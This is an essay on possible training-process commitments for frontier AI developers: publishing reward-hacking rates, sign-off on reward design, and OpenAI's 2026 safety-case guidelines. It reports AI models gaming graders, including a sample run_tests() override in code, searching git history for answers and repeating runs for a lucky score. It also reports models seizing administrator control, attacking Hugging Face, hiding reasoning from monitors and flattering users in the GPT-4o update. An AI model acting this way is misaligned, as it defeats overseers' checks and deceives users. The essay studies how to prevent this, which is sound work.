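# Candidate forms of training-process commitments for frontier AI developers

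## How reinforcement learning rewards a model, and what a commitment could bind

A training-process commitment is a developer's promise about what it will reward, measure, review or rule out when training its AI models. More familiar safety promises concern what a finished model can do or how the company releases it. Training-process commitments matter mostly for frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, and mostly for the reinforcement learning (RL) stage of training. In RL, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and an update to the model makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

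In July 2026 an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task. By mid-August OpenAI had its largest planned reinforcement learning (RL) run on hold and was adding controls during RL to discourage reward hacking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task. The promises a developer could usefully make about reward hacking depend on how an RL run works.

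### One training run, step by step

A training run draws on a collection of environments, each of which is a task with its own instructions, tools and scoring. One environment might give the model a broken program to repair, and another a spreadsheet and a question about its contents. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, mathematics and coding environments came first, and office work such as filing reports is now a major area of growth.

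An episode is one attempt by the model at a task in an environment, from start to final score. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) formally describes each token as an action, with the reward arriving only at the end. If the environment supplies tools, the episode also includes the model's use of them, such as running code or editing files, so episodes vary greatly in length.

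The grader is the program or model that scores an episode or part of one. The simplest grader is a pass/fail check, which *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) describes as returning 1 if the output meets a fixed criterion of correctness and 0 otherwise. In a coding environment, the check is usually a set of tests that run the model's program. Real runs can add reward models (models trained separately to judge answers) and penalties for unwanted behaviour. Reward design means everything that determines the score: the tests, graders, reward models and penalties, and the weight of each.

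The update comes last. Its aim, as *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) sets it out, is to raise the average reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,],$$

where $x$ is a task, $y$ is an attempt at it, $r$ is the score and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour. One widely used method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model attempt the same task $K$ times and compares the attempts with each other. Attempt $k$ gets an "advantage"

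$$A^{(k)} = \frac{r^{(k)} - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon},$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the $K$ scores and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the push grows with the size of the number.

Suppose the model tries a coding task eight times and two attempts pass. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Every token in a passing attempt gets the same +1.73, including those that contributed nothing or were mistakes. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

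### Outcome-based reward, process-based reward and reward hacking

The pass/fail check is an outcome-based reward, which depends only on the final result of an episode. A process-based reward is given for individual steps, based on how the model does them, regardless of the final result. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists pieces of reasoning, tool calls and turns in a dialogue as possible steps.

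Scoring the steps gives the developer some say over how the model gets to an answer, but it is not necessarily safer than scoring the outcome. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are hard to hack when the verifier is trustworthy, but they carry no information about which steps helped. Process rewards carry that information, but they usually come from a trained model, which can be biased or badly calibrated and which the model in training can learn to exploit. The resistance of outcome rewards to hacking depends heavily on the verifier, and in practice verifiers have exploitable flaws.

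*Steering RL Training*, a study of ways to reduce reward hacking, uses a hole of this sort. The prompt tells the model to write its solution as a method of a class called `Solution`, and adds that the grader will evaluate it by calling a function named `run_tests()`. The environment defines its test function before the model's code runs, so the model's code can define another function with the same name and replace it. A model that should write a sorting routine could submit this instead:

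```python
class Solution:
    def sort_list(self, xs):
        return xs        # sorts nothing

def run_tests():
    pass                 # replaces the real tests
```

The grader calls `run_tests()`, gets no error, and returns a reward of 1. In the study, a case counts as reward hacking when the solution passes only the evaluation that the model wrote for itself. The study describes the loophole as similar to mistakes researchers could make when building coding environments.

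Suppose the task is hard and that submission, which overwrites the tests, is the only one of eight attempts to pass. The other seven are honest failures. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The hack therefore gets an advantage of about +2.65, more than an honest success got in the earlier example, and each honest failure gets about −0.38. A hack gets the same advantage as a real solution with the same reward would, and that advantage is especially large when every other attempt fails.

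Developers know this problem well. NIST, the US standards agency, writes that they must design training tasks carefully so that models do not converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Epoch AI's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as a mark of a good environment, and achieving it takes many rounds of revision. So developers already have a commercial reason to look for hacks, and they probably already measure some of what a commitment might require.

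The larger worry is scheming, which means behaving well in training or testing in order to pursue other goals later. Some researchers think training choices affect its likelihood because RL can change a model's habits. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that RL can make a model more persistent and perhaps even teach it to think about how its developers evaluate it, which a model must do in order to scheme. The link is still partly conjecture, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists whether RL in flawed environments induces misalignment at all as a topic for research.

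### What published safety frameworks bind

Most large developers have published a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 edition), the fullest comparison of these frameworks, covers twelve companies. METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models. The frameworks mainly concern capability thresholds rather than training methods. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and the company must have safeguards in place once a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such levels. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and calls for safeguards before deployment. "Critical" capability could open new routes and calls for safeguards during development as well.

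METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. All twelve include deployment safeguards, and eleven include measures to prevent theft of model weights. Eight set conditions for halting development, and these are the provisions that affect training most directly. Meta commits to stopping development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. OpenAI's guideline is to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard.

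In both cases the trigger is what the model can do. A developer whose model stays below every threshold could reward it for almost anything, with graders of any quality, without triggering them. A few policies come somewhat closer to addressing training. Amazon lists data review and alignment training among its examples of safety measures. xAI sets a limit on behaviour, a dishonesty rate below one in two on the MASK benchmark, but it applies to deploying a model and not to how xAI trains one. Google DeepMind has exploratory levels for misalignment, but these also describe an ability, namely reasoning well enough to evade human control.

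None of the nine elements that METR counts concerns rewards. This is a little odd, because one reason METR gives for halting development in the same survey is that developers can detect and address some risks, including deceptive alignment, only during training. (Deceptive alignment is close to what this section calls scheming: the model appears aligned under monitoring but secretly pursues conflicting goals.) METR doesn't argue for this claim about training. If it is right, the frameworks contain the least about the stage at which developers can correct this risk.

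The survey is partly out of date. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, while METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, analysed the rewritten policy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* and concluded that honesty about constraints is better, on balance, than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. The same standard will apply to any promise about training. OpenAI has also added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the framework's risk processes apply to models the company has deployed externally, and in some cases to models deployed internally when the risk is that a model circumvents oversight.

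*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight kinds of information that companies could share before a frontier training run, including its dates, its computing power, the pre-training data, the expected capabilities and the plan for monitoring risks during the run. The list does not mention reward design or reward-hacking rates, although a generous reading of the monitoring item could cover reward-hacking rates.

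The nearest thing to a set of training-process commitments came from OpenAI in late September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say developers should avoid reinforcing reward hacks, tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and store transcripts of the model's activity so that nobody can alter them. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before or while it acts, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to hide what monitors look for. Several senior managers should each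 be able to veto a run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

OpenAI presented all this as early guidance that it expected to revise, and said it was still working on a framework to codify it. By November it described some of this guidance as practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal deployment, or from internal to external deployment. Reviews at those boundaries are much coarser than a review of each change to reward design, since graders and penalties may change many times during the research stage.

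### Three candidate commitments and three tests

Three forms of commitment would go further into the training process:

- The developer publishes the reward-hacking rate of each training run, meaning the share of episodes in which reward hacking occurs, as estimated by a stated detector (a classifier, a model or human reviewers that flag suspect episodes).
- The developer requires internal safety sign-off, the approval of named people without which a change may not proceed, before anyone alters the reward design.
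- The developer limits how long episodes may run, or restricts the kinds of outcome-based objective it trains on.

The candidate commitments constrain a developer to very different degrees. A company can publish its rate and keep training exactly as before, but capping episode length means giving up part of its method. Comparing the commitments fairly requires asking the same questions about each.

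Checkability depends on who could detect a breach and from what records. The company holds all the relevant records, such as episode transcripts, the version history of the grader code and the log of approvals. Outsiders are beginning to see some of them. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its models, records and staff. METR's access is to include training transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest RL run. The commentator thezvi objected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so for now the evaluators are getting access to records without the job of checking OpenAI's promises against them.

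Commitments differ in how much they would weaken or delay the finished model. One safeguard might take a day of staff time, while another might rule out training on long tasks. Competitors who made no such promise would face neither burden.

A developer might game a commitment by following its wording without achieving its purpose. This is the same problem as reward hacking, with the developer in place of the model and the commitment's wording in place of the grader.

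Suppose a developer completes a hypothetical RL run of 1,000,000 episodes across 500 environments, an average of 2,000 episodes each, and its detector flags 30,000 episodes (3%) as reward hacking. The flags might be spread evenly, at 60 per environment, or they might all come from 15 broken environments in which the detector flagged every episode. The flagged share would be 3% in either case, but an even spread would suggest a habit that the model shows everywhere, while the concentrated flags would suggest that 15 graders need repair.

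The detector can miss real hacks and flag honest episodes, so 30,000 flags does not necessarily mean 30,000 hacks. Its recall is the share of real hacks that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest episodes that it flags. With a false-positive rate of 3%, it would flag about 30,000 episodes in a run that contained no reward hacking.

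## The case for publishing reward-hacking rates for each training run

A developer that promised to publish a reward-hacking rate for every training run would mostly be reporting on something it already has a commercial reason to look for. NIST notes that frontier developers have described efforts to detect and prevent reward hacking while training models on coding tasks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026, the company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the training process. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers also read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. At least one developer, then, already has a review process in place. Publishing a rate would also require a fixed definition of reward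 hacking and a measured error rate for the detector, which would take real work, but much less than building the review from scratch.

Reward-hacking rates would also be available before a model's release. Anthropic calls behaviour during RL its most abundant source of data when it first studies a new model. In that data, it noticed that Opus 4.8 mentioned graders, checkers and hidden tests more than earlier models seemed to. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a related trend in several checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 model. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which graders reward a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite, and a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. If each copy then writes code in the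 style its grader supposedly likes, the model is following the grader over the developer. This tendency grew from the early to the late checkpoints, before any safety training.

A developer that saw a trend like this halfway through a run could still fix its graders. Tests of the finished model come later and may also miss the problem because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that seeks its grader's approval may score well on alignment tests for that reason. They distinguish this disposition from reward hacking, and neither implies the other, but both show up first in training records.

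Outsiders would gain the most, because at present they can compare only released models, on tests they build themselves. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the highest rates in xAI's Grok 4 and the lowest in Anthropic's Claude models, and finds that RL training for reasoning substantially raises the rate. Evidence on whether more capable models hack more is mixed. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) cites two benchmarks on which they generally do, each with one company's models as the exception, and a third on which they hack less. Rates from one developer's successive training runs, measured with the same definition and detector, would avoid much of this inconsistency. If a company's rate rose from 1% to 4% between two runs, its customers and regulators could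 ask it to explain the increase. Comparisons between companies would be weaker, since each trains on its own environments.

No one appears to have proposed exactly this commitment. Højmark and colleagues come close. They argue for looking for reward-seeking "during training, not only after deployment" and recommend auditing checkpoints, but they do not ask anyone to publish a rate. Rogero lists harder-to-exploit environments, monitoring and changes to training prompts as remedies.

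### What a disclosure would have to specify

A bare percentage would support very little of this case. A usable disclosure would state:

- the definition of a hack, including the borderline cases that the developer counts and the ones it leaves out
- the detector, its version, and whether it reads only the model's actions or its chain of thought as well
- the detector's recall and false-positive rate, and how the developer measured them
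- the denominator, meaning which episodes the percentage is a share of
- the rate in each environment, or at least each type of environment, and at each stage of training
- how many of the flagged episodes earned a reward

A reward-hacking rate can depend heavily on how reward hacking is defined. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* defines it as behaviour that an imperfect reward function scores highly but its designer would have scored low, so a hack that fails to earn the reward doesn't count. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counts attempts. Gui gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects. The network was blocked and each project's later history was removed so that there was no answer to find, but nearly every model still looked for one.

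Gui grades these searches by severity. Looking through the project's version history for later changes is low, digging unlisted objects out of the raw storage of git (the version-control system) is high, and searching the rest of the disk for newer source code or hidden tests is critical. Gui counts it as honest work to list the full history with a routine command, even if that turns up a later change, or to reproduce a fix that the model remembers from training. A developer that counted either as reward hacking would report a higher rate from the same transcripts.

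Some hacks fit none of these tiers. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes notes the model made while repeating a measurement to get a better result, including "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". The code didn't change between runs, so only luck could improve the score. Most people would probably call this a hack, but a detector for tampered tests would miss it.

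A detector can also produce false positives. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi describes a check of 18 transcripts in which Anthropic suspected that the model was underperforming on purpose. In 16 of them, the model had found a way to get more points from the grader but declined to use it because it regarded doing so as gaming the evaluation. A detector that flags any written mention of gaming the grader would count those 16 as hacks.

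A correct count of reward hacks can still produce a misleading rate, depending on the denominator. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had a model audit 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at a set of software problems. By Rogero's account, the auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Those cases would make up a smaller share of all 731 attempts, unless every attempt succeeded. For a training run, possible denominators include all episodes, the episodes that contributed to an update, and the episodes in environments where someone has found a loophole. A developer that reviews only a sample should also explain how it drew the sample, since one that favours suspicious transcripts will overstate the rate for the whole run.

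A run's average reward-hacking rate can hide whether the rate rose or fell during training. Suppose the true rate in four equal stages of a run is 0.5%, 1.5%, 3.6% and 8.0%. The average is 3.4%, and the model hacks more as training goes on. If the same rates came in reverse order, the average would still be 3.4%, but the decline would naturally suggest that engineers had found the loopholes and closed them.

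### Why rewarded hacks matter more than attempted ones

RL strengthens whatever scores well, so a hack's effect on the model depends on whether it earns a reward. In the earlier GRPO example, the one hack among eight attempts got an advantage of +2.65. If the tests had caught it, all eight attempts would have failed and the model would have learned nothing from the task. If the tests had caught it and two honest attempts had passed, the hack's advantage would have been about −0.58, and the update would have made hacking less likely. Two runs with the same share of attempted hacks can therefore produce quite different models.

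Rogero calls the point almost true by definition and cites some evidence from Alibaba's Qwen Team, which tracked a coding model's benchmark score during training with and without a blocker for reward hacks. When the team blocked certain commands that reached GitHub, the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

Even a count of rewarded hacks needs the stage of training beside it. Suppose a share $q$ of the attempts at one task are successful hacks and all the others fail. Leaving out the tiny constant in the GRPO formula, each hack gets an advantage of

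$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

The push each hack gets is 2.65 when one attempt in eight is a hack, 1 when four are, 0.38 when seven are, and zero when all eight are. It is therefore largest when the hack is new and rare. In an environment where the model already hacks every time, the model learns nothing further from this method, even though the count of rewarded hacks is at its highest. The 15 broken environments in the invented run, where the detector flagged every episode, could be like this. If so, the damage happened earlier, and a single total for the run would not show when.

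The rate of attempts is still worth publishing. Gui thinks the models learned the searching as a shortcut in earlier training environments that leaked the answer. This is an inference, because Gui studied finished models and could not watch them learn it. If Gui is right, the rate of attempts at the start of a run roughly measures what previous training rewarded, and the rate of rewarded hacks measures what the current run is adding.

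### Correcting for detector error

The invented run from earlier had 1,000,000 episodes, of which the detector flagged 30,000, or 3%. To get from there to the true rate, let $p$ be the true share of hacks, $f$ the flagged share, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate. Flags come from real hacks that the detector catches and from honest episodes that it flags by mistake:

$$f = pR + (1-p)F.$$

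Subtracting $F$ from both sides gives $f - F = p(R - F)$, and so

$$\text{true rate} = p = \frac{f - F}{R - F} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works only if recall is higher than the false-positive rate, since otherwise a flag is no evidence of a hack.

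Suppose the detector's recall is 60% and its false-positive rate is 1%. The true rate is then (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or about 3.4%, which is about 33,900 hacks. The detector caught about 20,300 of them and missed about 13,600. The other 9,700 flags, nearly a third of the total, were false positives on episodes without hacking. The flagged rate of 3% is close to the true 3.4% only because the false positives happen to offset most of the missed hacks.

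If the developer improves the detector so that recall rises to 90%, with the same false-positive rate, it would flag 0.034 × 0.90 + 0.966 × 0.01, or about 4.0%, of episodes in the same run. The published rate would rise from 3.0% to 4.0% even though the model and the training had not changed, so a company that publishes raw flag rates would look worse after improving its detector.

A fall in recall is more worrying. If recall fell to 30%, the detector would flag about 2.0% of the same episodes, and the run would look cleaner. Recall could fall even if nobody changed the detector. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's September 2026 model, is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. A detector that relies on the chain of thought would probably have lower recall on such a model. Developers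 would therefore have to measure recall again for each run and publish the corrected rate alongside the raw one. When they change detectors, they could also run the new one on a stored sample from the previous run to show how much of any difference comes from the detector.

The share of false alarms is easy to estimate. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of the 30,000 flagged episodes, they should find about 680 real hacks. Misses are harder to find, because a random 1,000 of the 970,000 episodes that the detector passed would contain only about 14. Planting known hacks in the data gives a quicker estimate of recall, but only for the kinds of hack that someone thought to plant. Whatever recall OpenAI's monitoring had on familiar hacks, it was close to zero on one that went unnoticed in 2026. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for over two months,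 first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control, and OpenAI learned of it only when the activity crashed the system in early July 2026.

Low rates are also hard to measure, because false alarms alone could account for every flag. To tell a true rate of 0.1% from zero, reviewers would need to know the false-positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, so they would have to read a large share of the flagged cases themselves.

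### What developers disclosed in 2026

Most of the reward-hacking figures in the 2026 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a new model, come from dedicated tests, which put a model in situations that encourage hacking. The rest come from training and show how often the model hacked in the episodes it was trained on.

Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers two such tests. One uses difficult coding problems from Anthropic's training distribution on which earlier models had often hacked. Anthropic counts hacks both with a classifier and with hidden tests that an honest solution should also pass. The other uses impossible tasks, so the model can only give up or hack. Anthropic runs it once with minimal instructions and once with a prompt telling the model not to hard-code the test cases and to speak up if the task is unreasonable. OpenAI's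 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports on a similar test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on.

| Model | Dedicated test | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hack-prone coding problems (both counts) | 0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible tasks, minimal instructions | 50% | Anthropic |
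| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible tasks, told not to hack | 23% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Impossible tasks, minimal instructions | 55% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Impossible tasks, told not to hack | 35% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Going beyond the authorised target | 0% | OpenAI |

For Opus 4.6 alone, measured reward-hacking rates range from 0% to 50%, depending on the task and the prompt. METR got a higher figure on tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode, where Rogero reports that the model tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts. These figures are all correct, and they are useful for comparing models, such as Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on one fixed test, but they don't measure how often Opus 4.6 hacked during training.

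OpenAI's card for Astra also reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This category is broader than reward hacking, and the tasks simulate use of the model after training. The card's change log shows how hard it is to keep such measures stable. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised its section on models that reason about how someone will grade or monitor them. It stressed that it measured only what the models write in their chains of thought, and removed a comparison plot to reduce confusion.

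Google DeepMind also publishes cards, and its *Model cards* index includes one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026. The index lists names, dates and links, so anyone comparing reward hacking across Gemini models would have to read the cards one by one.

Figures from actual training are much scarcer. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and described the kinds of concerning behaviour it saw, but the training review in the system card gives no overall rate. The Opus 4.8 card does report that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent.

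That is the closest thing to a published reward-hacking rate in these cards. It covers episodes that are plainly hacks or attempts at them, such as presenting an answer that the model's own reasoning had shown to be wrong, but also episodes in which the model was only suspicious, such as wondering whether the task "might be a trap". One of the clearest forms of hacking in the card, recovering reference solutions from git history or leftover build files, appears in a separate list without a rate. The training review gives no recall or false-positive rate for the model that read the transcripts, and no count of the episodes that earned a reward.

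Højmark and colleagues cite the same card for a much higher rate of a related behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, found awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. The fiftyfold gap is partly a matter of definition, because awareness is a looser category than speculating about how to satisfy the grader against the task's intent. But some of the gap may reflect reasoning that the model never wrote down. The reported increase across models is also uncertain, because Anthropic compared the Opus 4.8 result with what it had "anecdotally found in prior models". Some of the increase may come from using a model better at spotting the behaviour, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the transcripts for Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 read them for Opus 4.8.

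## The case for safety sign-off on changes to reward design

A change to the reward design is easier to identify precisely than a reward-hacking rate, which is an estimate of what happened over perhaps a million episodes. When someone edits a grader, adds a penalty or raises a weight, the version history records the change, its author and its date. Under a sign-off commitment, named people would have to approve such a change before it took effect.

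The main advantage of sign-off is that it comes before any model has trained on the grader, when a fault is easiest to fix. A reviewer who routinely asked whether the model could alter anything the grader relies on would have a good chance of spotting the `run_tests()` loophole, and the repair might take a few lines of code. During the run, training reinforces the hack most strongly while it is still rare, so the model may have learned it thoroughly by the time it is common enough to affect a published rate. Engineers would then have to repair the grader and either return to an earlier checkpoint or try to train out the habit without just teaching the model to hide it.

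Sign-off also makes particular people responsible. If a run's reward-hacking rate rises from 1% to 4%, dozens of engineers may each have contributed a little, whereas an approval records who gave it. And a reviewer can object to a reward that no hacking detector would flag, because a reward can be badly wrong without any model tampering with a test, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

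On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The main source on the causes is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later. It is a company's account of its own mistake, and OpenAI calls the explanation an early assessment, but it is unusually specific about the reward.

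OpenAI's staff test many small adjustments to training independently, combine them into one model and then evaluate that model for launch. During RL, several reward signals score each response. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and these ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

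Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights, so this example of how that can happen uses invented numbers. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Two new signals, both based on user reactions, score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. Each new signal gets a weight of 0.25, and the primary signal keeps the rest.

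| Reward in use | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Primary signal and one new signal | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| Primary signal and both new signals | 0.650 | 0.750 |

The honest answer still scores higher when either new signal is added alone, but the flattering answer scores higher when both are added. The reversal is abrupt under the GRPO formula because, when the method compares just two attempts, the better one gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap between their scores. An engineer who tested each signal separately would see no change in what this pair of answers taught the model.

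OpenAI's tests before launch gave little warning. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare their reactions, people seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI's A/B metrics include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the company was partly checking the model against the same kind of signal it had just trained on.

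No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good quantitative results and launched the model because the users who had tried it responded well. It now calls this the wrong decision. Two days after the rollout, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

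OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. It was also adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. These reviews all apply to the finished model, and OpenAI did not promise that anyone would have to approve a new reward signal before training on it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post from a few days earlier, does mention the reward. In it, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise any new check on later changes to the reward.

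Sign-off might have stopped the update. A reviewer would have asked what thumbs-up ratings reward that the primary signal discourages, and people at OpenAI already knew enough to answer. The reviewer could then have required a sycophancy test before approving the ratings as a reward signal. But reviewers might also have seen the same encouraging results as everyone else and approved it. Reviewing each change separately would have been an especially weak check, since each one looked fine. Memory and fresher data may not count as reward design, in which case reviewers would have seen only part of the problem. The episode is therefore a much stronger argument for reviewing the combined reward, alongside whatever else has changed in training, than for reviewing one edit at a time. Publishing a reward-hacking rate would probably have helped even less, because a detector built to find tampered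 tests would not flag flattery.

### OpenAI's guidelines for approving a training run

The closest existing model for sign-off is OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, which rely on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that older safety-critical industries have used safety cases to argue that a system is safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and counted training and fine-tuning as development. OpenAI's guidelines apply safety cases to individual RL runs.

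*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI's training team writes a safety case before starting or continuing a frontier RL run. The safety case covers alignment training, containment (keeping the model inside its sealed computing environment) and live monitoring. Reward design falls under alignment training, for which the team tunes the graders against hacks, has AI agents find and repair flawed RL environments, and has people review the datasets. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI wants specific thresholds for this behaviour, above which a run could not go ahead.

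Another team member then writes a dissent, looking for gaps in the safety case and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to respond. In most internal reviews, the people who know a system best usually want it to go ahead, and the dissent addresses this weakness. In the GPT-4o case, a dissenter would have had to turn a feeling that the model was slightly off into a written argument, and someone would have had to answer it.

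The safety case then goes to the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. According to IT之家, OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, including its use as a grader. That matters for reward design because a misaligned grader could pass its faults on to every model it scores.

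OpenAI has put only some of this into force, as far as its public statements go:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Pausing a run after an alert | Staff were expected to do this by August 2026; the automatic pause is a September guideline |
| Safety case before a frontier RL run | September guideline; OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases |
| Review of RL environments and graders | September guideline, which OpenAI said it was putting into practice |
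| Written dissent, individual vetoes, performance reviews | September guidelines, which OpenAI said it was putting into practice |
| Safety review between research, internal deployment and external deployment | Required, as of November |

The August rule on pausing is the most precise. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The rule covers all RL training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that by November, OpenAI had also built a central control that can cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Both measures deal with what a model does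 during a run, but neither requires anyone to examine the reward that led to the behaviour.

The stage reviews are also in force. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards each time, and says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a board committee may oversee them, but neither is required. This is a much weaker check than giving each of three named people the power to refuse.

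In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi calls the September guidelines a good list of aspirations. He thinks adopting them fully would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but he doubts it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all the power. The GPT-4o case supports a veto for technical staff, since only expert testers noticed anything wrong and they had no power to stop the launch.

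Safety cases may also be a poor fit for this kind of system. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers normally argue that a system is safe under specified conditions and in its intended use, leaving adversarial use aside. That is hard to do for a grader in RL, because the update strengthens whatever scores well, so training in effect searches the grader for weaknesses. A safety case for a reward would therefore have to cover answers that its designers never expected, and a reviewer can't check those by reading the code. Sign-off can catch foreseeable faults and leave the rest to monitoring.

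### Approving a run and approving a change

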